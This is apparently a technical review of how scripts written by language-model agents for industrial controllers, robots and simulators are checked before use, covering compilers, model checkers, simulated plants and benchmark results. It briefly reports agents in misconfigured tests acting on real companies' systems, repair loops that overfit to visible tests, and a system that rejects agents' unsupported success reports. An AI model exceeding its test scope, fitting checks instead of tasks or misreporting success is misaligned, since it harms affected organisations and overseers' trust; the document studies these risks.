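# Checking scripts written by language-model agents before they run on simulators and real equipment

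## How an agent's script is checked before it runs

Language models now write code that operates physical equipment and engineering simulators, such as control programs for factory machines, scripts for laboratory instruments, motion routines for robots, and input files for flow calculations. An *agent* is a language model that writes a script, reads the result, and revises the script in a loop. A faulty script can break equipment or ruin a sample. In a simulator, it can produce a wrong result that looks sound. Laboratories and manufacturers therefore use *gates*, which are checks that a script must pass before it may run on the real system or before anyone accepts its result.

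Programmers of ordinary software have checked their work this way for decades, usually with tests that are kept with the code and take almost no effort to run. Physical tasks rarely come with such tests, so somebody has to build the gate. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) survey agents that program robots, laboratories and industrial controllers. They conclude that programs are becoming easy to produce, while trustworthy evidence about what they do is increasingly scarce. The gate can also be wrong. It makes a *false acceptance* when it passes a script that fails its task or breaks a safety rule, and a *false rejection* when it blocks a script that was correct and safe.

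### One command through the loop

Suppose an operator asks an agent to make a machine grip a workpiece and then lift it. The machine runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors in a fast, continuous cycle. The agent writes a script that closes the gripper, waits half a second, and then raises the lift.

The agent submits its script to a gate, which checks it before it runs. If the script passes, the controller executes it, the sensors record what happened, and the agent reads the result. If the gate blocks the script, it returns an error message to the agent, which revises the script and resubmits it in a *repair loop*. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) describes the simplest form of this loop, in which a model produces a candidate and external code returns either a pass or a description of the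 failure, repeating until a candidate passes or the budget of model calls runs out.

If the gripper is slow and needs 0.7 seconds, which the machine's specification permits, the lift rises and leaves the workpiece behind. The script sent every command in the right order but never checked that the gripper was holding the workpiece before moving on. A better version waits for the sensor signal that confirms the grip. The timings here are invented, but the case comes from *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which measured failures of factory control programs in a simulated plant.

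### Four questions

Would a gate have stopped the half-second script? That depends on which of four questions the gate answers.

- Does the code build and run?
- Does it stay within limits?
- Does it achieve the task?
- Is the task the one the operator requested?

The half-second script builds, runs and stays within the machine's limits on speed and travel, but it fails the task whenever the gripper is slow. The version that waits for the sensor achieves the task, yet it may still be the wrong script. For example, the operator might have wanted the part raised to a camera and held there, while the script raises it and sets it down again. *Fidelity* means agreement between what someone requested and what the script or simulation does.

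Li and colleagues cite several measurements of how far the answers to these questions can differ. ViLaIn, a system from 2024, translates instructions into files for a planning program. At least 99% of its files are grammatically correct, but in its hardest domain only 58% lead to a plan that a validator accepts. More recently, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 wrote simulated environments in which robots learn a movement by trial and error. On three of the tasks, the code ran without error in nine of ten attempts, but none of those runs produced a robot that could do the movement. A file can also set the wrong task. On the Planetarium benchmark, 94.4% of GPT-4o's planning files were solvable, but only 24.8% matched the description they came from. Newer models should do better, but a gate that tested only for solvability would have passed nearly all of those files.

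### Kinds of gate

A *compiler* tests whether a script builds by translating it into a form the controller can run, and stops at syntax or type errors. A *static check* reads the code without running it and can catch some problems that a compiler misses. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 such checks in eight categories. Some look for forbidden imports and file access, others for control logic that returns the same output whatever the input. Static checks mostly test whether the code is well formed and uses only permitted operations. They also err on the side of caution. In one run, a security check raised warnings from the seventh iteration on because it did not recognise names that the script had defined inside nested helper functions.

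*Model checking* is an automatic search through a program's possible states for one that violates a stated property, such as "the lift never moves before the gripper holds the part". It can determine whether the script stays within limits, and sometimes whether it reaches its goal. Its main strength is its coverage of cases. But an engineer has to write the property and describe the *plant*, the physical equipment and process that the controller acts on. If the engineer describes the gripper as closing within 0.4 seconds, the script that waits half a second passes, even if the real gripper takes longer.

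Bounds, schemas and interlocks mainly enforce limits. A *bound* is a fixed numerical limit on a device setting, such as a maximum voltage. A *schema* is a machine-readable definition of the fields and values a request may contain, so the agent fills in a form instead of writing free code. An *interlock* is a protection in the equipment or its control software that blocks unsafe actions, whoever requests them. An interlock might stop the lift from driving into a guard rail, but it would not stop an empty gripper from rising.

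Running a script in a *simulator* can show whether it achieves its task. A controller needs *closed-loop simulation*, in which the program's outputs change the simulated equipment and the equipment's sensor readings return to the program. Without those readings, a slow gripper would have no effect on what the program does. Someone must also write code that defines success, and that code can have faults too. Li and colleagues report an audit of seven robot benchmarks that found 22 bugs and four design limitations. One checker counted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin. Other faults were in the instructions and starting positions. After the auditors' revisions, one method's measured success rate on a group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%.

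When there is no simulator state to check, a second model can judge success from camera images. On FailBench, a collection of robot manipulation outcomes, the best of thirteen such judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. A model can also write the success test, but if the test and the script misread the request in the same way, the incorrect script passes. PyRUA-DataFarm, a system for generating robot training data, reduces this risk by having one role write the success test and freezing the test before another role writes the program.

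*Human approval* is the gate best suited to checking whether the script performs the requested task, since the person approving it may have made the request. It works only to the extent that this person reads the script and can foresee its effects.

Designers combine these checks. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a trapped-ion laboratory's system, which combines a static check, an isolated simulation, preset bounds on every simulated hardware operation and human approval of sensitive operations. The simulation record shows only whether the hardware operations stay within their limits, so a script that is harmless but runs the wrong experiment can pass the automatic checks.

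### Simulators as rehearsal and simulators as product

A simulated lift is useful to the gripper's operator only as a forecast of the real one, and its accuracy depends on how well the simulator models the equipment. Kim and colleagues' simulated plant includes response times and the handover of workpieces but leaves out contact forces and deformation. It can therefore reveal a lift that starts too early, but it cannot reveal a part that slips out of a closed gripper. A *digital twin*, a simulation of one particular machine kept close enough to the original to test commands meant for it, narrows the gap between simulation and equipment but needs constant upkeep.

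Simulation and real hardware can differ even when the hardware consists purely of logic. *FPGAgent* (2026), which concerns code for reconfigurable chips, reports that designs may pass simulation but still fail on the physical device, where data movement and resource management differ. Its system therefore also runs each design on the board and sends any error logs back to the model.

When an engineer asks for a simulation of a hospital queue, or of carbon dioxide spreading through rock, the simulation is the final product, so no later run on a machine will reveal a mistake. The simulation can finish without errors and still have the wrong physics. Monks, Harper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* why such models are hard to check automatically. A computer can test whether a solution to an optimisation problem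 is feasible and how well it scores, but a simulation model often has no comparable sign of correctness. Their language model produces structured data that must satisfy a schema, and fixed code then turns the data into the simulation, so that a person can inspect each stage. They could compare the results for eight test diagrams with models that people had coded or with exact formulas, but a user with a new problem usually has neither. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) poses as an open question whether agents' errors in simulation modelling are mostly of the kind that a build-and-run check catches.

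Engineers who rehearse a script must also check that the test is separated from real systems. In 2026, agents in misconfigured tests acted on the systems of real organisations, as Anthropic disclosed in July and Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

### How many accepted scripts are wrong

Someone who relies on a gate wants to know what share of the scripts it lets through are wrong. Three quantities determine the answer. Let p be the share of submitted scripts that are correct, s the rate at which the gate passes correct scripts, and f the rate at which it passes wrong ones. Of all submitted scripts, a share ps are correct and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The wrong share of accepted scripts is the second of these divided by their sum:

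(1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In an invented example, the gate passes every correct script (s = 1) and one wrong script in five (f = 0.2). If an agent that is right 70% of the time submits 100 scripts, all 70 correct ones pass along with 6 of the 30 wrong ones, so about 8% of the accepted scripts (6 of 76) are wrong. If the agent is right only 30% of the time, the same gate passes 30 correct scripts and 14 wrong ones, so about 32% of the accepted scripts (14 of 44) are wrong. Readers who are told that a gate "catches 80% of errors" therefore also need to know how often the agent errs before they can judge how far to trust the scripts it accepts.

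False rejections also raise the share of accepted scripts that are wrong. If the gate blocks half of the correct scripts (s = 0.5), that share rises from 8% to about 15% for the first agent, because the gate still accepts 6 wrong scripts but only 35 correct ones. The camera judge, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, is a less artificial example. If its false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, about 11% of what it accepts would be wrong at p = 0.7, and about 41% at p = 0.3.

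The share of wrong programs that a gate passes, f, depends on the model that wrote them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 17 models on a set of short programming problems, using a basic test suite as the gate and a much larger suite to judge which programs were correct. The basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, and a fixed test misses more of them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found on the same kind of problem that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often. The formula shows how both findings can hold, because weaker models write more wrong programs to begin with. Suppose the gate passes every correct program (s = 1), and take invented values for p. A model that is right 95% of the time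 with f = 0.31 leaves under 2% wrong among its accepted programs, while one that is right 10% of the time with f = 0.015 leaves about 12%. A laboratory that replaces its model therefore has to measure its gate again.

### What retries do

Most agents get more than one attempt. With the gate at s = 1 and f = 0.2, the agent that is right 70% of the time gets 70 correct scripts and 6 wrong ones through on its first attempt at 100 requests, and the gate blocks 24. The agent then retries those 24. If each attempt is independent of the last, about 17 correct scripts and one or two wrong ones pass, and the gate blocks about 6. If the agent keeps retrying until every request has an accepted script, about 92 of the accepted scripts are correct and 8 are wrong. Retrying therefore raises the share of requests with a wrong accepted script from 6% to about 8%.

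If A = ps + (1 − p)f is the chance that an attempt passes, then the share of requests that end with a wrong accepted script after at most N attempts is 1 − (1 − A)^N times the share of accepted scripts that are wrong, given above. Iyengar proves the matching result for correct answers. Retrying adds correct and wrong accepted scripts in the same proportion, so it cannot lower the share of accepted scripts that are wrong.

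The 70% agent gains 22 good scripts and 2 bad ones per 100 requests, which may be worthwhile. For the 30% agent, wrong scripts rise from 14% of requests to 32%. That agent is better left switched off if a bad script does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a good one does good, because it writes roughly 30 good scripts for every 14 bad ones. Stroebl and colleagues ran a similar calculation on real programming samples. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. Damaging equipment can easily do more than four times as much harm as one successful run does good.

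Assuming that attempts are independent is optimistic, because requests differ in difficulty. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved an average problem in a mathematics set 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would yield at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model could almost never solve 44 of the 128 problems. Such differences can greatly increase the number of wrong scripts a gate accepts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 70% agent always succeeds on 70 requests and always fails on the other 30. The gate still accepts 6 wrong scripts on the first attempt. But the agent keeps retrying the rejected requests, and each new wrong script has another one-in-five chance of passing. After three attempts the gate has accepted about 15 wrong scripts, and without a limit on attempts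 it eventually accepts all 30. (A deterministic gate always gives the same verdict on an identical script, so resubmitting one unchanged does not give it another chance to pass.) Stroebl and colleagues observed a milder form of this effect in practice, with false acceptances becoming more frequent in later attempts, when mostly hard tasks remained.

### Attempts guided by the gate

In a repair loop the attempts are dependent, because the agent bases each one on the gate's error message about the last. Suppose a simulator reports that the lift started 0.2 seconds before the grip was complete. The agent may lengthen the wait from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. The script now passes the simulated case but fails on any gripper that takes longer than 0.8 seconds to close. Because the agent revised the script to fit the one case the gate tested, the chance that a wrong script passes is no longer the f measured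 on first attempts.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured this in ordinary software. A model wrote repairs for 449 reported faults in open-source programs. The researchers checked each repair with a generated test and kept the developers' own tests hidden. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 repairs passed the generated test on the first try, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the developers' tests. The other 220 went through a repair loop of up to 15 rounds. Only 22 of them then passed the generated test, and 14 of those (63.6%) failed the developers' tests. For GPT-4o, the failure rates were 33.0% for repairs that passed on the first try and 59.1% for those that passed after the loop. The numbers are small and the models old, and the repairs that needed the loop presumably concerned harder faults, so guidance from the generated test does not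 explain the whole difference. When the researchers hid the generated test from the model and returned little more than a pass or fail, 8 of 14 Claude repairs still failed the developers' tests.

Feedback can still help, depending on what the message contains. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* compared messages in a text-based game and found that listing the commands admissible at that point worked much better than only saying that a command was inadmissible. Without tests, a Qwen model in *ExecCritic* (2026) resolved 61.2% of software repair tasks. Feedback from tests that Qwen had written lowered this to 57.3%, while feedback from tests written by the stronger GPT-5.6 raised it to 65.3%.

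A robot study by Aphale and Singh, summarised by Li and colleagues, suggests that the diagnosis may matter less than expected. Fixed advice rescued 85.3% of 252 failed programs within five retries when it matched the type of failure and 86.1% when it was meant for a different type, compared with 68.3% for fresh attempts without advice. On a task where a robot had to grasp a nut by its rim, however, the advice was to grasp it by the centre, and fresh attempts did better (97.5% against 82.5%). A laboratory that wants to know how often its gate accepts wrong scripts therefore has to check the scripts that leave the repair loop, using a test whose results the agent never receives.

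## Compilers and model checkers for factory control programs

PLCs run conveyors, packaging lines, oil pipelines and parts of the electric grid, as well as grippers and lifts. Engineers were model checking industrial PLC programs by 2015, well before language models wrote any, so the first repair loops for generated PLC code could use existing compilers and model checkers. The properties these tools can establish depend on how a PLC executes its program.

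### The scan cycle and a short program

A PLC repeats a short cycle, called a *scan*, while it has power. It reads its sensors into memory, runs the whole program once from top to bottom, writes the results to the motors and valves, and starts again. The program never pauses in the middle of a scan. To wait half a second, it starts a timer and checks it on every scan until the time is up.

An international standard, IEC 61131-3, defines the languages for these programs. *Structured Text* is the one that most resembles ordinary programming. This invented example raises a lift once the gripper holds a part:

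```
FUNCTION_BLOCK RaisePart
VAR_INPUT
    Start      : BOOL;   (* operator's button *)
    GripClosed : BOOL;   (* gripper sensor *)
    AtTop      : BOOL;   (* switch at the top of the lift *)
END_VAR
VAR_OUTPUT
    RaiseLift  : BOOL;   (* lift motor *)
END_VAR

IF Start AND GripClosed THEN
    RaiseLift := TRUE;
END_IF;
IF AtTop THEN
    RaiseLift := FALSE;
END_IF;
END_FUNCTION_BLOCK
```

A `BOOL` is either true or false, and `:=` stores a value. A *function block* is a reusable unit of code that keeps its values from one scan to the next. `RaiseLift` therefore stays true after the operator releases the button, until the lift reaches the top.

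The order of statements matters because a value that changes early in a scan affects every later statement that reads it. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program GPT-4o wrote for a shift register, a row of four bits that all move one place along on a signal while a new bit enters at the front. The program overwrote the first bit before copying it to the second, so the new value spread through the whole row. When a 0 entered the row 1111, the result was 0000 instead of 0111. The outputs stayed wrong for two scans, until a reset corrected them. The program compiled, and a check of only its final outputs would have missed the error.

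### Proving one property

To have a model checker verify that the lift never rises while the gripper is open, an engineer must state the requirement in terms of the program's variables: at the end of every scan, if `GripClosed` is false, then `RaiseLift` is false.

The search begins in the state where `RaiseLift` is false and tries all eight combinations of the three inputs. Seven of them leave the lift off. The eighth, with `Start` and `GripClosed` true and `AtTop` false, switches it on, and since the gripper is closed the property still holds. The model checker then moves to the new state, with the lift on, and tries the eight combinations again. Four have `AtTop` true and stop the lift. In two of the remaining four, `GripClosed` is false and the lift keeps rising. The model checker reports the steps that led there:

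| Scan | Start | GripClosed | AtTop | RaiseLift after the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |

The gripper has opened on the way up, and the program does not react. The program would have passed a test run in which the grip held. The engineer, or an agent in a repair loop, can change the second condition to `IF AtTop OR NOT GripClosed THEN`. The search now covers both states with all eight inputs, sixteen cases in total, and finds no violation and no new states. The property therefore holds after any number of scans, for any sequence of inputs.

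Real factory control programs have many states, because each stored bit can double the number and a single 16-bit integer can multiply it by 65,536. Tools such as nuXmv, a widely used model checker, handle large sets of states together as logical formulas. The result is still inconclusive if the search runs out of time or the program contains something the tool cannot translate.

A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote. A program that never raises the lift satisfies this property, so the engineer needs a second one to rule that program out, such as one requiring `RaiseLift` to be true whenever `Start` and `GripClosed` are true and `AtTop` is false.

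### What the proof leaves out

`GripClosed` is a bit in the controller's memory. If the sensor sticks at true, or the gripper closes on nothing, the corrected program raises the lift without the part and the proof is still valid. The model also leaves out the lift's momentum. The PLC reads its sensors once per scan, so it can detect an opening gripper up to one scan late. A lift that needs 0.2 seconds to stop then keeps rising for that long after `RaiseLift` becomes false. The property still holds during that time because it concerns only the variables at the end of each scan, but the lift is rising with the gripper open, which the engineer wanted to prevent. An engineer can add the gripper and the lift to the model, but only with assumed timings, which may be as wrong as the 0.4 seconds in the earlier example.

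According to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), which presents a verifier for small open-hardware controllers, several established PLC verifiers do not model how many bits the controller uses for a number. One of them is PLCverif, which translates PLC programs for model checkers. On a controller with 16-bit integers, 20,000 + 20,000 overflows to −25,536. A proof that ignores integer width can miss this overflow, and a correct compiler would not prevent it, because the fault is in the program's own arithmetic.

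### Who writes the model and the property

*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model with a compiler, a model checker and an engineer. The language model first turns a plain-language specification into a plan that lists the machine's states and the conditions for moving between them, then turns the plan into Structured Text. MATIEC, an open-source compiler, checks the syntax. Errors go back to the language model one at a time, because a single missing semicolon can trigger several more error messages. Next, the language model translates the specification into the input language of nuXmv, the model checker. nuXmv searches for violations, which also go back to the language model. The engineer can step in during the process.

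The team tried this on a miniature factory with a storage rack. The plan allowed a cycle to start only if someone had pressed the red button and the arm was empty. The first program required only the button press, but the version produced after the checks also required an empty arm.

The system's best-known result is a rise in the pass rate from 47% to 72%, where passing means only that a program compiled. The researchers took 40 test files from OSCAT, an open library of PLC functions, and generated one program for each. The best configuration, a fine-tuned Code Llama 34B with compiler feedback, produced 29 programs that compiled. This figure did not involve model checking, and the researchers used the same kind of compiler check to guide repairs and to count passes. Experts also scored the code without knowing which model had written each program. For correctness, they gave GPT-4's programs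 2.25 out of 10 without the pipeline and 7.75 with it.

A nuXmv proof gives limited assurance in this design because the language model writes the program, the formal model and the properties, and can misread the specification the same way in all three. Even when the formal model is right, the code may differ from it.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised this second objection in *Agents4PLC* and checked the code itself. In their system, several agents divide the work of looking up documentation, planning, writing code and repairing it. Once a program compiles, PLCverif translates it for the model checker, so the proof no longer depends on a language model describing its own code correctly. In their worked example, a lamp should light when the first of two buttons is on and the second is off. The property states that whenever a scan ends with the buttons in those positions, the lamp is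 on at the end of that scan. The generated program satisfied this property, but a program that kept the lamp on all the time would too, because the property does not cover the cases in which the lamp should be off.

Users can supply their own properties. If they don't, a language model drafts them from the request, industry standards and general safety requirements, so the properties and the code may again share the same misreading of the request. The evaluation used 101 human-written properties for 23 tasks. Ten of the properties were trivial because they checked for assertions that the reference code did not contain. With GPT-4o, all 23 programs compiled, but only 8 of the 16 easy ones and 2 of the 7 medium ones passed. When the coding agent did not receive retrieved documentation, easy passes rose to 11 and medium passes fell to 1. The sample is small, and the paper is unclear about what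 counted as a pass, describing it once as meeting the functional requirements and once as a share of code that compiles.

Human authors make mistakes in properties too. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reused a later, 117-task version of this benchmark and had PLC engineers audit it. The engineers found defects in the test criteria of 43 tasks. The team corrected wrong constants, contradictions, tautologies and other faults, and had revised 53 tasks by the end. A tautology is true of every program, so every program passes it, while a wrong constant can make a correct program fail or a faulty one pass.

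### How much a compiler's pass is worth

Manufacturers have extended Structured Text in different ways, so code for a Siemens controller may not compile for one that uses CODESYS, a rival platform. An open-source compiler such as MATIEC does not support all these dialects. In *AutoPLC*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) reran LLM4PLC without its human user and found that MATIEC sometimes reported errors in correct code. The language model then tried to repair faults that did not exist.

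Yang and colleagues used the manufacturers' compilers to check generated code. Their system first plans the program in plain language, then retrieves three solved examples in the right dialect and descriptions of useful library functions, and writes the code. If the compiler reports errors, the model patches the affected lines, starting with the variable declarations, because one bad declaration can cause many later errors. It has at most three rounds to fix the code. The process took 52 seconds and cost $0.13 per task.

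With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than 90% of the programs for 914 tasks compiled. For 151 functions from a Siemens library, 92.7% compiled, compared with 15.2% when the same model worked alone. That rate fell to 66.2% without the repair loop and to 60.3% without the retrieved examples. The examples came from the same libraries as the tasks. The researchers excluded examples whose names overlapped with the task's, but they acknowledge that some with similar logic probably remained, so the rates may be lower on unfamiliar work.

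Checking that a program compiles doesn't require anyone to write a property. In tests of 71 programs that had compiled, only 35 passed all their tests. The sample was not random, since it included only tasks on which a competing system's program had also compiled, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model. Even so, a compilation rate above 90% gave little indication of how many programs would work. On the original 23 Agents4PLC tasks, 78% of AutoPLC's programs passed model checking, which is a stricter test.

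Five people with PLC experience also reviewed some of the generated programs. One objected to a motor program whose interlock between forward and reverse relied on the state of a button. The relay responds after a delay, so the button does not show what the motor is doing at that moment. A compiler has no information about this delay, and a model checker has it only if someone included it in the model.

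### Runtime checks that decide delivery

SemaPLC, which Tu and colleagues developed at the manufacturers Midea and KUKA, adds a third kind of check and does not let the agent decide when it has finished. The agent first reviews its program against the developers' checklist, which covers, for example, whether every output has something driving it and whether the program can issue two conflicting commands at once. The compiler then builds the program within the existing project. Finally, the agent loads a test copy onto a running PLC environment, forces the inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with the ones it expected.

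The surrounding software delivers the program only if its logs show that the current version has met every requirement. If the agent reports a success that the logs do not support, the software records the check as not done. Any edit cancels all earlier results, so the agent cannot rely on old passes after a repair that introduces a new fault. Each check allows two repairs, and further edits do not reset that count. If the program still does not meet every requirement, the software reports the task as incomplete and lists the unresolved checks for an engineer.

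In one task, from a coking refinery, a control block had to use the value 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor failed, with the sensor fault taking priority. An early version compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. The agent found the error by simulating low flow, then corrected the program and repeated the checks.

The agent derives its runtime tests from the same request as the program, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that if it misreads the request, both can be wrong in the same way. They therefore graded the programs with separate tests that the agent never saw.

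For the 117 standalone tasks, the hidden grader was a model checker with 607 properties. A program passed if the model checker confirmed at least 80% of its properties, so a program with five properties could violate one and still pass, even if that one was the rule about the lift and the gripper. On average across seven language models, 72.6% of the programs passed, compared with 55.3% when the same agent had no tools or PLC guidance. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 82.1%.

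Another 65 tasks required code that fitted into a larger plant project. The researchers compared the code's outputs with those of a hidden reference program, both in normal operation and with out-of-range inputs. The average score was 52.2 out of 100. GPT-5.5's programs all compiled, but its score was only 65.4.

Tu and colleagues also added the checks one at a time, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

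| Checks in use | Programs that compiled | Output score (0–100) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 | 34,000 |
| Checklist | 70.8% | 30.3 | 60,000 |
| Checklist and compiler | 83.1% | 43.7 | 74,000 |
| Checklist, compiler and runtime tests | 84.6% | 54.1 | 129,000 |

The runtime tests hardly changed how many programs compiled, but they raised the output score by about ten points, which suggests that they caught faults the compiler could not. But the agent also had more chances to revise its work at each step, and the researchers did not separate the two effects. With all the checks in use, the output was still wrong in 24.4% of the hidden comparisons. Most of these errors came from scenarios in which an input had exceeded its limits, which is when a correct response from the controller matters most. Alarm outputs did not count towards the score.

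In a separate analysis of delivered programs, the hidden model checker also gave inconclusive results for all 174 properties of the 32 programs that used a standard timer. The script that waits half a second for the gripper relies on a timer too, so the checker might have reached no verdict on it. Tu and colleagues count inconclusive properties as failures, so some of the programs that failed may have been correct.

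The published scores combine the programs that the gate accepted with those it reported as incomplete, so SemaPLC's false acceptance rate is unknown. Readers also cannot rank the four systems by their published rates because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the tasks and success criteria differ. Midea and KUKA already use SemaPLC, and internal project reports cite an average saving of 45% in PLC development time, but without a controlled comparison. Programs must still pass plant-specific tests before they go into operation, and engineers still commission them on site.

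## Testing factory control programs in a simulated plant

A simulated plant can test, without risk to a real machine, whether a control program makes a lift carry a part. Neither a compiler nor a model checker can establish that. Kim and colleagues released such a plant, PLCWorld, in October 2026, with 100 tasks for generated Structured Text programs.

### How program and plant take turns

PLCWorld alternates between the program and the plant on every scan, according to three equations:

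```
(C[t+1], Y[t]) = Exec(C[t], X[t]; Δt)
P[t+1]         = F(P[t], Y[t], θ[t], Δt)
X[t+1]         = H(P[t+1], θ[t+1])
```

X stands for the program's inputs and Y for its outputs. C is whatever the program stores between scans, such as a running timer. P is the state of the plant, θ is the external conditions, such as the operator's start signal, and Δt is the scan interval. `Exec` runs the program once. F then moves the plant forward by one scan interval under the new outputs, and H computes the sensor readings for the new state, which the program receives on its next scan.

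In one of the easy tasks, a scan lasts 10 milliseconds and a gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close on a product. In a hypothetical extension of this task, a program closes the gripper, waits 0.15 seconds and raises a lift. If the gripper needs 0.20 seconds, it is still closing when the lift motor starts after 15 scans. The simulated product is still resting on its support, so the lift rises without it. The "holding" sensor stays false throughout, and a program that read it would have waited another five scans. The same faulty program succeeds if the gripper closes in 0.10 seconds.

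F is a set of rules for each task, not a general physics engine. It tracks response times, handovers, positions and, in some tasks, speed, mass or clearance. Kim and colleagues have not compared its responses with measurements from real equipment, so a program that succeeds in PLCWorld could still fail on a machine that behaves differently.

### Tasks, scores and deliberate faults

To write the tasks, Kim and colleagues studied 2,201 PLC programs and related files from industrial projects, along with wiring drawings and equipment manuals. They then invented new machines with similar control problems. Half of the tasks involve controlling how devices move, and half involve handling workpieces. An easy task has a single function, such as pushing one product out of a pocket. A medium task combines several functions of one job. In a hard task, independent jobs must share equipment, such as a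 turntable used for assembly, inspection and rework.

Each task has several sets of conditions, which vary the starting state, device speed or request timing within the ranges the task description allows. A case is one program running under one set of conditions, and the 100 tasks have 473 cases in total.

Every case receives two scores. *Task success* means that the plant reaches its goal by the deadline, in the required order, and stays there for as long as required. A completion signal sent too early does not count. A *safety violation* is a breach of any listed rule, such as moving before the start signal or driving a device against an interlock. A program can succeed at the task and still commit a violation, for example by delivering every workpiece but breaking a rule on the way.

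The evaluator that assigns these scores can also wrongly reject or accept a program, and Kim and colleagues tested it for both errors. They wrote a reference program for each task to check for false rejections, and these programs succeeded without a violation in all 473 cases. They also wrote 72 programs that solved 67 of the tasks in other ways, and the evaluator accepted all 378 runs. To check for false acceptances, they wrote 542 programs with deliberate faults. Each triggered the rule it was meant to break under at least one set of conditions, but in 16 of the 739 runs the fault did not show. For example, a wait that is too short does no harm when the gripper is fast.

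Four practitioners with at least five years' experience also reviewed the task descriptions, and the team revised 18 of the descriptions. These checks are strong evidence that the evaluator enforces its rules, but they cannot reveal a hazard that no rule covers.

### The Execution Gap

Kim and colleagues define the *Execution Gap* of a check as the share of accepted cases that go wrong in the plant. If A is the set of cases whose programs passed the check, F the cases that failed the task (not the plant function above), and W those with a safety violation, then:

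Execution Gap = |A ∩ (F ∪ W)| / |A|

In an invented example, three programs have ten test cases between them. The first program passes the check, but in one of its three cases the gripper is slow and the program leaves the part behind. The second passes the check and succeeds in all four of its cases, but in one of them it moves the lift while a guard is open. The third fails the check, so its three cases are left out of the Execution Gap. Two of the seven accepted cases went wrong, so the Execution Gap is 2/7, or about 29%. The success rate is 60%, because it covers all ten cases and counts the open-guard case as a success.

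The Execution Gap is the share of accepted cases that are wrong. It follows the earlier formula for false acceptances but counts cases instead of scripts. Its value depends on the check. For their main comparison, Kim and colleagues used a weak check, which tests whether a program parses, declares its inputs and outputs correctly, and uses only supported language features.

They asked six models to write each program three times, in a single reply without tools or feedback. The instructions warned that a command does not prove that the physical action has finished. These are the results for four of the models, out of 1,419 cases each:

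| Model | Accepted cases | Success, no violation | Success with violation | Failure, no violation | Failure with violation | Execution Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,393 | 873 | 16 | 289 | 215 | 37.33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,170 | 811 | 57 | 185 | 117 | 30.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,299 | 656 | 42 | 302 | 299 | 49.50% |
| GPT-4o | 219 | 27 | 4 | 134 | 54 | 87.67% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash has a smaller Execution Gap than GPT-5.5 but produced fewer clean successes, because more of its programs failed the initial check. A model can therefore have a low gap because the check filters out its weaker programs before they run in the simulated plant.

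GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of the easy cases and 84.09% of the medium ones, but only 24.51% of the hard ones. In the hard tasks about moving devices, 65% of its runs broke a safety rule. Competition for shared equipment may be only part of the reason, because those tasks also have 128 input and output signals on average, compared with 9 in the easy ones.

Kim and colleagues also reran the same programs with twice as much time to finish, though they left the internal deadlines in some tasks unchanged. GPT-5.5's success rate rose by only 1.34 percentage points. Across all models and systems, only 45 of the 2,429 cases that had missed a completion deadline now succeeded, so most of these programs had not failed simply because they were slow.

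### Do checks during generation help?

The direct programs had no help from compilers or model checkers. Kim and colleagues therefore adapted LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC, the four systems that check and repair their own code, and ran each once on all 100 tasks with GPT-5.5. They compared the results with one of GPT-5.5's direct runs. The token counts come from a separate test on 18 of the tasks:

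| Method | Task success | Execution Gap | Median tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 61.10% | 39.22% | 11,510 |
| LLM4PLC | 57.93% | 44.35% | 48,280 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.85% | 48.84% | 73,110 |
| AutoPLC | 63.00% | 40.69% | 30,960 |
| SemaPLC | 55.39% | 45.53% | 523,880 |

None of the four systems reliably improved on direct generation. AutoPLC's lead of 1.9 points is well within the uncertainty (95% interval −6.3 to 10.4). Agents4PLC and SemaPLC scored 9.8 and 7.3 points below the average of the three direct runs, and both intervals exclude zero. But the intervals don't include the variation between repeated runs of the same system.

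The comparison used altered or rebuilt versions of these systems. LLM4PLC ran without its human engineer, and AutoPLC without the component that learns from correct programs. Kim and colleagues had to rebuild Agents4PLC from its description because the published code was incomplete. They also limited model checking to 120 seconds, which was rarely enough. Checking ran out of time on 63 of LLM4PLC's 100 tasks and 69 of Agents4PLC's. When they later gave LLM4PLC's 63 unfinished models 300 seconds each, 61 still did not finish. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of what completed model checking could achieve.

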